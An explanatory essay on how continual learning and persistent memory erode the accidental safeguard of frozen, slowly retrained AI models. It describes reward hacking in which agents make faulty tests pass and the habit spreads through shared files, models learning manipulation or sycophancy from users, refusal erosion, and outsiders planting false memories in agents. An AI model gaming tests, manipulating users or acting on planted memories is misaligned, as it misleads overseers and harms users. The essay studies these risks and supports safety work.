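# How cheap continual learning removes an accidental safeguard in AI safety

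## How AI models are trained and released, and what it means to learn after release

Continual learning is learning that continues after an AI system is released and in use. Most AI models have had very little of it. A company trained a model over months, stopped training, tested the result and released it, and any learning from users had to wait for the next model. Companies did this because training was slow and expensive. Nobody designed it as a safeguard, but it limited harm. A model that learns nothing from its users cannot learn which kinds of flattery or pressure work on them, and its behaviour stays close to what testers saw. Products with memory and methods for retraining models on live use are now weakening this safeguard.

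### What training changes

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pretraining a current model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

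Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific body of data, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, as with a mathematics problem, or from people. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions, people ranked competing answers, and a second model trained to predict those rankings supplied the reward. Refusal training uses the same techniques to make a model decline certain requests, such as requests for working malware. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

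Post-training can noticeably change a model while using far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-3 in petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation: 3,640 for pretraining, 4.9 for fine-tuning on example answers, and 60 for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2 percent as much computation as pretraining, though these figures leave out the cost of paying people to write and rank answers. The effect of an update also doesn't depend much on how far it moves the weights. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared successive versions of several openly released models. Post-training shifted the weights by about a thousandth of their overall magnitude and changed behaviour sharply, while pretraining shifted them by a third and changed behaviour slowly.

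Text that a user types enters the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* describes as the model's "working memory." The window holds all the text available to the model while it composes a response, including the response itself. In a conversation, the window fills up turn by turn because each new request contains the whole exchange so far. The context windows of Anthropic's current models hold up to a million tokens. A session is a stretch of interaction that shares one context window. When the session ends, the model's weights are unchanged, and it can no longer use the text unless some other part of the product has saved it.

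### The usual order of release

Bengio and colleagues divide AI development into six stages: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, integration, release, and monitoring with updates. During post-training, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Integration turns a model, such as GPT-5, into a system, such as ChatGPT, by adding a chat interface, filters, web access and whatever else the product needs. A system's behaviour can therefore change while the model inside it stays the same.

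In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), University of Oxford researcher Fazl Barez reduces the sequence to four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the developer stops changing the model's weights. His example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Its developer trains it on code up to some date, freezes it, checks whether it will write malware and whether its code is secure, and releases it. Programmers use the frozen CodeBot for months. Eventually the developer gathers their feedback, trains a second version, tests it and releases it. An update cycle is one such round, from one release to the next.

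Training and use never overlap in this scheme, so a government institute that tests CodeBot before release tests the same model that programmers will use. Its findings hold until the next version comes out. Barez concedes that companies reveal little about how often they update a model without changing its name, so outsiders have to take some of this on trust.

Bengio and colleagues describe developers who fine-tune new versions on top of old ones, which keeps a large model current without a second pretraining run. This update cycle has been slow partly because of the work around the training, such as gathering usable feedback and repeating the tests. It has also been slow partly because neural networks tend to overwrite what they learned before when they train on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

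Companies have clear commercial reasons to escape this cycle. If CodeBot's training data ends in January, it does not know the programming libraries released in March, and it will repeat a mistake on the same project no matter how often its user corrects it. Much of a human employee's value comes from learning on the job. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes the usual method as "expensive and slow" and argues that the world does not provide its lessons in neatly packaged datasets.

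### Four levels, and one coding assistant

A system can acquire this ability in more than one place. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe any AI system, learning or not, by an internal state, *z*. The state can include earlier inputs and outputs, saved memories, the weights and other settings. When a user enters an input *x*, the system draws its output at random from the distribution

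*p*(· | *z*, *x*)

which assigns a probability to every output the system could produce, given that state and that input. After each turn, an update mechanism works out the next state from the input, the output and any feedback that came back from the user or the surroundings. If the mechanism does nothing, *z* keeps the value it had at release, *z*₀, and the output depends on *x* alone. The answers still vary, since the draw is random, but the odds are the same for every user and on every day. Once *z* can move, the same question may get a different spread of answers in June than in January, or from one user to another.

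Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish four kinds of system by what can change in *z*. CodeBot can illustrate all four. Suppose Ana, a programmer, works in a team that writes dates with the year first. On Monday CodeBot puts the day first, and Ana corrects it.

If CodeBot is frozen in their strict sense, it handles every request independently. Ana's correction does not carry over even to her next request on Monday unless she types it in again.

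At the first level, the system learns within a session. Ana's correction stays in the context window, so CodeBot writes dates properly for the rest of Monday's conversation. When she opens a new session on Tuesday, the old mistake returns, and her colleague Ben, who has his own sessions, never saw any improvement. CodeBot's weights have not changed. Even so, learning within a session can measurably improve performance. Türkoğlu reports that putting worked examples into GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 64.3 to 71.2 percent. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. Anthropic now eases the limits of the window by automatically summarizing earlier parts of a conversation, which lets a session continue past the window's size.

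At the second level, the system has a store that it can write to in one session and read from in another. CodeBot saves a line about the date format on Monday and loads it on Tuesday, so Ana doesn't have to repeat herself. Ben will still get the old mistake unless the whole team shares the store. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, works at this level. Each session begins with a fresh context window, to which the software adds instructions the user has written and notes Claude has made from the user's corrections and preferences. These influence the model, but it may not always follow them. According to Anthropic, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's notes, whichever limit it reaches first.

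The contents of a document store can greatly affect a system's answers even though the model's weights stay fixed. Türkoğlu describes a small test of a system that looked up documents before it answered. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, it correctly named 70 percent of the world leaders of 2016 and 4 percent of those of 2018. Swapping in a different copy changed the answers without retraining the part of the system that wrote them.

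At the third level, the system's own parameters change, usually its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues place test-time training here, in which a model's weights change in response to the inputs it receives during use. CodeBot now writes the year first on Tuesday without needing a note. If the developer keeps a separate copy of the weights for Ana, only she gets the new format. If all customers share one model, Ben gets it too, and so do programmers at other companies, some of whom may want the day first. The update can also change behaviour unrelated to dates. Refusal training shaped the same weights, and Barez points out that no barrier separates the weights behind safe behaviour from the weights behind skill.

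Real products mix these levels, and some designs fall between them. To find where a change is stored, an engineer can undo the possibilities one at a time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, lists the steps: clearing the context, removing the stored records, and restoring the earlier weights. If CodeBot still puts the year first after Ana opens a new session and deletes its notes, the change is probably in the weights.

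### What counts as continual learning

Researchers disagree about which of these levels count as continual learning. In January 2026, Barez used the term only for changes to the weights, and classed memory and document retrieval as ways of looking things up. The main reason was that harm is easier to repair outside the weights. Somebody can delete a stored document that causes harm, but removing harmful patterns from the weights means altering the weights, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Barez compares it to brain surgery. By May, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, were using the term for all three levels, including learning within a single session. They exclude new versions released by a company and one-off fine-tuning by a user, because neither adapts continuously and on its own.

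Other papers define continual learning more strictly. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) excludes a frozen language model with temporary context, because nothing in the system has been durably updated. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) accepts memory as a way to achieve continual learning but not as proof of it. It requires gains to survive delay and interference, remain open to revision when the world changes, and carry over to situations beyond the remembered ones.

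Those tests are sensible for judging whether a system has become more competent, but they are too strict for judging safety, where a change for the worse matters even if it generalises poorly. Suppose CodeBot saves a note saying that Ana is a security professional and dislikes warnings. Even if the note teaches CodeBot nothing that transfers to another task, it can make CodeBot refuse less on Tuesday than it did in its pre-release tests.

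From here on, continual learning means any lasting change in a released system's behaviour that comes from its own use, whether the change is kept in stored memory or in the weights. Learning that disappears when the session ends does not count, so a model that starts every session from *z*₀ is frozen even if it adapts during the session. The definition also includes a company repeatedly retraining its model on what users do, even if a person approves each update, because the change still comes from use. As the update cycle shrinks from a year to a week or a day, it becomes hard to tell a new version from a model that keeps learning.

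Whether continual learning is already here depends on the definition. Barez, considering only changes to weights, wrote that it had not arrived at scale for the most advanced models and was probably some way off. If memory is included, it was already in wide use at the time, since chatbots and coding assistants had begun to carry notes from one session to the next. The broader definition also fits what a tester needs to know, because a test of CodeBot at *z*₀ does not cover CodeBot with six months of notes, even if every weight is identical.

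The term "learning after release" is too broad because it covers both changes that are easy to reverse and changes that are not, so any claim about risk has to specify where the change is stored. If a model keeps what it learns in a file of notes, someone can delete a faulty line without losing the rest. A developer who finds the same fault in the weights can go back to an older copy, but that copy lacks everything useful the model has learned since.

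## The accidental safeguard: what slow and costly retraining prevented

An accidental safeguard is a feature that an organisation adopts for cost or convenience and that also happens to limit harm. For example, court records were public long before the internet, but they were kept on paper in a courthouse, and anyone curious about a neighbour's divorce had to go there and search by hand. This inconvenience protected people's privacy, but nobody was responsible for preserving it, and it disappeared when courts put their files online to improve their service.

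When a company designs a safeguard, it makes someone responsible for maintaining it. At CodeBot's developer, the team in charge of refusal training decides what share of malware requests the model must decline, measures that share before each release, and treats any drop as a fault to fix. Nobody has a target for how slowly CodeBot should learn. If engineers cut the update cycle from six months to a week, the company sees faster improvement and no decline in its safety metrics, even though it has lost a safeguard.

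Developers can also delay training deliberately as a safeguard. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks to work on securing its weights and on alignment, which means making a model's aims match what people intend. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 describes the plan in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Amodei has also proposed a waiting period before a developer uses a newly trained internal model for AI research, so that testers can examine it. Because these delays have a stated purpose, outsiders can ask whether Anthropic kept to them and whether they were long enough.

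### Six limits and the harms they held back

The old arrangement limited harm in six ways, and a new product can remove some of them while leaving the others in place.

Most obviously, slow retraining limited the number of update cycles. If a developer retrains CodeBot twice a year, it can change in response to people's reactions only twice a year. This held back any harm that a system can reach only by trial and error, such as learning over many attempts which kinds of pressure make users give in.

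When the developer did retrain, it pooled feedback from all users and released one model to everybody. Such a model can learn that flattery pleases people on average, but not that Ana gives in when she fears looking slow or that Ben gives in late in the day. Pooling therefore hindered manipulation tailored to one person. Developers pooled feedback into one model because running many users' requests together through the same weights saves money. Knoche (2026) points out in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that separate weights for each user or session would lose that saving.

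A system that forgot each session when it ended could not build on what it had found out. A frozen CodeBot might notice on Monday that Ana stops checking its code once it sounds confident, but it would have to notice this again on Tuesday. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), an essay about AI systems that act on their own, observes that until recently, anything a model concluded by reflecting on its goals also disappeared when the chat ended.

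A frozen model also gave testers a fixed object to test. It could not change in harmful ways after they finished, so any fault they missed had at least been present during testing.

Developers also chose the training data. CodeBot's developer could remove any practice tasks that rewarded bad behaviour before post-training. A system that learns on the job learns from the work it is given, and the 2026 essay compares it to people who do the same. Staff rewarded for billable hours can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. The essay cites an early AI case in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. Developers could also leave dangerous material out of pretraining. A malicious user could teach that material to a learning system one piece at a time,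 which is harder to spot than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

This limit was always imperfect, because developers make mistakes in the tasks they choose. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, warned that intensive training can amplify misbehaviour if the reward in even one of them is flawed.

The last limit came from the order of training. Nothing altered the weights after release, so safety training done at the end of development stayed in force until the next version, which limited the erosion of refusals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and extends it to other precautions, such as tests and data filters, which also depend on no later learning undoing them. Under continual learning, the last mover is whoever used the system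 most recently. Knoche adds that refusals could fail even if the learning never touches them directly. A model trained to refuse deception has an internal representation of deception, and if later learning shifts it, the model may no longer detect deception in a request it used to refuse.

The levels of learning affect these limits differently. A personal notes file lets a system remember earlier sessions and adapt to Ana individually, but it doesn't change the safety training in the weights. Retraining one shared model every few hours makes updates much more frequent and adds users' behaviour to the training data, but the feedback is still pooled across users.

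### The argument in four premises

The case that losing these limits matters can be set out as follows.

1. Some harms take many rounds, in each of which a system acts, gets feedback and changes.
2. Two things kept the rounds few: the cost of retraining, and the deployment lag, which is the time between a model's behaviour towards users and the release of a version that has learned from it.
3. Little else kept them few.
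4. Cheap continual learning removes both the cost and the lag.

If all four hold, harms of this kind become possible unless somebody builds a new restraint. Whether a system uses its extra rounds to learn manipulation or something harmless, such as date formats, depends on what the feedback rewards.

The first premise holds only for harms that take many rounds of changes to develop because they have several parts, each rare at the start. Developers have always changed their models between versions, and one change can be enough to cause a cruder fault. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, became markedly more flattering after a single update in 2025.

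Suppose CodeBot can keep a user in conversation by first hinting that the user's colleagues doubt their work and then offering reassurance. By chance, each part appears in one conversation in 1,000, independently of the other, so the pair appears in one in a million. A developer that trains once on 100,000 conversations will probably never see the pair. But suppose the hint keeps users talking even without the reassurance, and training on that signal makes it appear in half of all conversations. The next 100,000 conversations will contain the pair about 50 times, so training can reinforce it. One round would probably have missed this tactic because it can reinforce only what the old model already did, but later rounds start from behaviour that earlier ones produced.

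The second premise holds only if cost includes more than computation. Post-training takes little computation, so the greater obstacle to frequent updates was the work around it, from gathering feedback to repeating the tests. Release intervals had also begun to shrink without any continual learning. 机器之心's list of Anthropic's models, which omits some versions, dates Claude 1 to March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus to February 2024. Between April and September 2026, the company released at least four models. A new model may not be a response to users' feedback, so these dates give only an upper limit on the number of rounds of feedback, and even four rounds in six months is few.

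### From 2 cycles a year to 1,750

The coding tool Cursor has reached a five-hour cycle, which works out to 1,752 cycles a year (8,760 hours / 5 hours).

| Time between updates | Update cycles per year |
| --- | --- |
| Six months | 2 |
| One month | 12 |
| One week | 52 |
| One day | 365 |
| Five hours | 1,752 |

Small effects can compound over that many cycles. Suppose CodeBot uses some manipulative phrase in 1 percent of conversations, which is odds of 1 to 99, and each update multiplies those odds by 1.01. The phrase reaches half of all conversations after *n* updates, where

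1.01ⁿ = 99, so *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.01 ≈ 462.

At two updates a year this takes 231 years. At one every five hours it takes 96 days.

The comparison is unfair to the fast schedule because it assumes every update has the same effect. If people use CodeBot at a steady rate, six months of use produces 876 times as much feedback as five hours, so a developer can justify a much larger update. One large update may move a model as far as hundreds of small ones. The number of cycles is therefore a poor measure of pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes behaviour in some direction. Pressure also depends on the size of each update and on the amount and quality of the feedback behind it.

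The size of an update is hard to measure. *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2026) treats the magnitude of weight updates as a key factor in how much a model forgets, and derives the magnitude that minimizes forgetting. But Shiromani's comparison of released models showed that distance in the weights can be misleading for safety. Counting how many answers to a fixed set of test questions change after an update would be more useful.

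The quality of feedback determines whether small changes add up or cancel out. Suppose every update shifts behaviour by the same small amount *d*. If all 1,752 updates in a year shift it in the same direction, the total is 1,752*d*. If each shifts it in a random direction, most of the movement cancels, and the typical total is √1,752 × *d*, or about 42*d*. Random noise in users' ratings is therefore fairly harmless even when updates are frequent, but a consistent bias adds up. If users reliably give slightly better ratings to answers that agree with them, each update pushes behaviour the same way.

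A developer could run 1,752 retraining cycles a year on automatic checks of whether code compiles and put little pressure on CodeBot to manipulate anyone, while two cycles a year on a reward for time spent in the app could create much more. But frequent cycles do make multi-part tactics easier to reach and give a biased reward more chances to affect the model before anyone checks it.

### How far the cost of training has fallen

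The fourth premise depends partly on what training costs. The usual measure is the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability, which falls as developers find better methods and better data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and then related that score to training computation:

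*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is the capability score and *F* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The slope *k* measures how much capability rises with extra computation, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in computation, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If *C* stays fixed, ln *F* can fall by 0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77 a year, so the computation needed falls each year by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

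That figure is uncertain. The first two LLaMA families gave factors of about five and four, but LLaMA 3.1 gave 20, a result that Ho and colleagues distrust. Their full range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about three and a 1.3-fold yearly increase in the computation a dollar buys. If the gains in methods and hardware multiply, a training run that costs $10 million today would cost $1.3 million a year from now on the newer estimate and $2.6 million on the older one.

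Small experiments suggest slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains come to about 44 times in six years, or a little under twofold a year. Scale may explain part of the gap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in big ones, so experiments on small models can miss much of their value. No single yearly rate is very reliable, but the central estimates all point to falling costs.

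In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records, and that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

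The total covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which bases this on a clarification by McCandlish. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest Claude models used more. And 10²⁶ operations is still a lot, roughly 300 times what GPT-3's pretraining took. Matching last year's model has become cheap, but building a frontier model remains expensive.

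Continual learning, however, requires only a cheap change to an existing model. The same disclosures show that a developer can change a model's abilities considerably without improving pretraining, the stage that takes months. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly equal loss, and 机器之心 gives their scores on the index as 127 and 142.5. These figures leave out the cost of post-training, so they don't prove that such gains are cheap.

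### What else restrains developers

The third premise, that little else kept the rounds few, is too strong. Catastrophic forgetting also restrained developers, because a model that loses old skills is hard to sell, but this restraint is weakening. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites recent work in which a model's earlier knowledge often survived new training even when its performance seemed to have collapsed. *Memory Is Not the Bottleneck* (2025) found that mixing old examples into the new training works well if a developer has room to store them. Its own method, which also averages the weights over the course of training, matched or beat leading alternatives with about the same amount of computation as plain mixing. Forgetting was also an uneven protection, because customers complain when CodeBot gets worse at Python, but few will complain when it stops refusing requests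 it should refuse.

Separate weights for each user are still expensive, so Knoche expects ordinary chat products to do without them for now, and early uses to be updates computed in advance and shared among many users. But Knoche notes that a company may pay more than $200,000 a year for one senior engineer, so it might well pay for a private copy of a model that keeps learning from its code and internal messages. Such a copy also eases the privacy problem because it needs nobody else's data, and privacy rules limit whose data a developer may use more than they limit how often it trains.

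Technical difficulty is another restraint, but it could disappear suddenly, a possibility Knoche calls the "continual learning overhang". Current models hold enormous knowledge in their weights and can work with hundreds of pages in their context windows, but they can't transfer what they learn in the window to the weights. If someone found a method that did this well at full scale, abilities could jump quickly while safety techniques were still designed for frozen weights. There is little evidence that such a method is close. Knoche relies mainly on two research designs from Google, Titans and Hope, whose largest versions trained from scratch had 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, both less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

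Developers may also restrict continual learning on purpose. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will offer the public a system whose updates nobody can read and whose behaviour can drift any distance from that of the tested version. But it expects open versions to appear once continual learning is widespread. If these turn out to be much more capable than restricted systems, commercial developers will have a reason to offer them too.

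Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, never had all six limits. Anyone with a copy could choose new training data and remove the model's refusals, so the developer could never ensure that its own training came last. Other limits still applied. A person who retrains a copy at home does not have millions of users' reactions to train on, and so has little data for a long series of updates.

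A more accurate third premise would be that the other restraints were mostly accidental too. Forgetting and the price of separate weights are engineering problems, and many capable people are working to solve them. Developers' caution is deliberate, but it lasts only as long as they choose to keep it.

### Slow updates also delayed repairs

The best reason not to miss slow, costly retraining is that it delayed good changes as much as bad ones. If CodeBot gives dangerous advice in some unusual situation, a developer on a six-month cycle may have to wait months for a properly retrained version. In the meantime, the developer can add a line to the standing instructions that CodeBot receives with every request. The 2026 essay suggests that quick retraining on the failure could be a more robust fix than an added instruction, but it expresses less confidence that methods good at teaching skills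 continually will be equally good at teaching safe behaviour.

Developers can fix some faults quickly without retraining, by withdrawing the bad version and restoring the previous one within days. Fast learning helps most when the older versions have the same fault, because restoring one of them would not remove it.

It also helps only if somebody finds the fault in time. Suppose testers need two weeks to notice that CodeBot has started giving worse security advice. On a six-month cycle, the faulty version is still in use, and they can study it. On a five-hour cycle, CodeBot has been through 67 more updates by then, each trained on conversations with a model that already had the fault.

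## Memory that lasts between sessions

Persistent memory is any text or data that a system writes in one session and reads in later ones. It lets the system learn from use while its weights stay fixed.

### How a note gets from one session to the next

Suppose Ana tells CodeBot on Monday that internal tools don't need to check what people type into them. CodeBot objects that an attacker could exploit such a tool through a colleague's stolen account, and they move on. Whether this exchange affects their session on Thursday depends on four steps.

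In the first step, called extraction, the software passes Monday's conversation to a language model with instructions to pick out what is worth keeping. The model might write "Ana thinks internal tools don't need input checks" and leave out the objection. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can extract memories after every turn, while Claude does so at the end of a session.

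The software then stores the note. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial memory systems that developers can attach to a model. Mem0 keeps short snippets of plain text, Zep links its snippets in a graph, and MemOS adds details such as the period for which a fact holds.

In a later session, the software has to select which notes to retrieve. Some systems search for notes relevant to the question, and others load all of them. In early 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually added a fixed set of notes at the start of each conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues infer this partly from hidden instructions that users extracted from the products.

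Finally, the software puts the notes into the context window with the new question. In the simplest case the model receives

*p* = [*M*ᵤ ∥ *q*]

where *M*ᵤ is the set of notes about user *u*, *q* is the question, and ∥ means that the software joins the two texts. If the note doesn't mention that CodeBot disagreed with Ana, the model has no way of knowing it on Thursday.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and a file system, often write their own notes. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how this works in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. An OpenClaw agent has a long-term memory file, daily logs and a tool for searching them. Before the software compresses a full context window, it prompts the agent to save anything important. Other files, loaded at every turn, hold the agent's personality, its user's profile and its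 operating instructions. The agent can edit all of them, so something it picked up in conversation can become a standing instruction.

Several agents can also share a memory store. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives an early example, in which several copies of Claude Code working on one task may all read the same file of project instructions. A team's code and message channels can also serve as shared memory, since one agent can leave something there that another reads a month later.

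### What memory removes and what it leaves

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that tests before release rely on a system being the same for all users and over time, which is no longer true once it has memory. Other limits remain even with memory.

| Limit on a frozen system | With personal notes | With a shared store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It forgets each session | Removed | Removed |
| It treats all users alike | Removed | Removed between groups with different stores |
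| Its copies cannot influence each other | Remains between users | Removed |
| Its weights are fixed | Remains | Remains |
| Testers can get the tested version back | Yes, by deleting one user's notes | Yes, by deleting everyone's notes |

Copies of a model were never completely separate. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuaded users to post text online that would call up the same character in other people's chats. Those characters needed people to carry the text, but agents with a shared memory store can pass text to each other through it.

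Memory also shortens the update cycle to a single session. If Ana opens three sessions on each of 250 working days, her copy of CodeBot can change 750 times a year. The pressure behind each change is usually weak, because extraction records what Ana said without scoring CodeBot on her reaction.

### Stored profiles and sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that the facts don't justify. A profile could make it more likely by giving the model information about what the user already believes, and researchers have measured this in several ways.

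Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversations from 38 American students, who took their everyday questions to a study chatbot for two weeks and asked 90 each on average. The researchers summarized each student's conversations in a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

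Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30 percent of the time. A memory profile raised the rate by about 45 percentage points, compared with 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Profiles did not significantly change the rate for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though full conversations raised Llama's rate by 25 points. For the other three models, full conversations had much smaller effects than profiles, of 2 to 12 points. The researchers presented the profiles with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may partly explain why these summaries had a larger effect than the conversations they were drawn from.

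Bensal and colleagues separated the two causes. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morals, fed these to the memory systems, and then asked a question on which the misconception leads to a wrong answer. Their measure was

*S* = P(*y* = *y*\* | *y*⁰ = *ŷ*)

Here *y*⁰ is the model's answer without context, *ŷ* is the correct answer, *y* is the model's answer with the earlier conversation or notes from it, and *y*\* is the wrong answer that fits the user's misconception. The measure therefore counts only questions that the model answers correctly without context.

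| What GPT-5.2 received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

Mem0 did this damage on the moral questions with an average of 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens. Both the notes and the instructions around them contributed. In a follow-up test, the sycophancy rate on moral questions, averaged over systems and models, was 12.6 percent with a bare transcript. Adding the usual memory instructions to the transcript raised the rate to 21.4 percent, and replacing the transcript with extracted notes, without those instructions, raised it to 27.7 percent.

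The main fault was the one in Ana's example, where the extraction step kept the user's opinion and dropped the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the rate barely changed between conversations where the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7 percent) and those where it had argued against it (42.1 percent). If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9 percent, because the admission came from the user.

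Better extraction helps a good deal. When the researchers replaced Mem0's snippets with summaries that covered both speakers, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41 to 12.8 percent, and the system did slightly better on a separate test of recall. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions lowered the rate only to 26.5 percent. The summary method did not reconcile old claims with new ones, so the summaries would probably get worse as a user's history grew. Memory can also correct a model. When the user in the conversation had been right, notes from Mem0 or MemOS led the models to the right answer on about 87 percent of the moral questions they had initially missed.

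Both experiments probably overstate the average effect, because the Reddit scenarios all involved people in the wrong and Bensal and colleagues chose questions on which the stored opinion would mislead. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement more carefully. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and marked how well-founded each claim was. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Conversation from a different invented user also raised it, while long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly.

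PersistBench reports a far more alarming figure, a median failure rate of 97 percent across 18 models on its sycophancy questions. But Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. The result shows that almost any model from that period could fail in this way, but it can't be used to estimate how often users encounter such failures.

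The best single estimate for an ordinary profile is a rise of about seven points, but the effects are much larger when a note bears directly on the question. None of these experiments followed a profile for months. If Ana grows more confident each time CodeBot agrees with her, later notes may record a firmer opinion and produce even more agreement, but this loop is untested.

### False memories from outsiders

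A user's notes can mislead an agent by accident, but other people can also plant misleading notes in its memory deliberately. An agent reads web pages, emails and documents by strangers, and it may save some of what it reads. When a frozen system read a deceptive page, the effect ended with the session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a planted memory can influence an unrelated task weeks later, with nothing visibly wrong when the agent saves the memory or acts on it.

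An attack can reach an agent's memory in one session and take effect in another, and the delay makes it hard to trace. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found only six on such attacks. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested for them, so a developer who claimed to have solved the problem would have had no standard way to show it.

### Cheating that passes between agents

Bad habits can also spread without an attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents, built on six frontier models, received programming problems with one faulty automatic test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy a test. An agent could honestly report the fault or accept the failure, or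 it could cheat by making the faulty test pass. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats its purpose.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file containing their teammates' code from the previous round. Among those who saw a cheat marked as accepted in that file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, and the other OpenAI models showed the same tendency to varying degrees. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

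The shared file outlasted the sessions in which agents wrote the code, so the experiment shows stored work changing what other agents do. To test whether the agents carried the habit elsewhere, Vaid gave them a new problem and an empty file. When the earlier conversation was still in the context window, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. The habit barely carried over when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, with figures of 39 and 32 percent.

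In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. What lasts therefore seems to depend on what is stored. A summary of the day's work may omit the trick, while a code repository keeps it for every later agent to copy. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in a long-lived shared memory would cause lasting misbehaviour.

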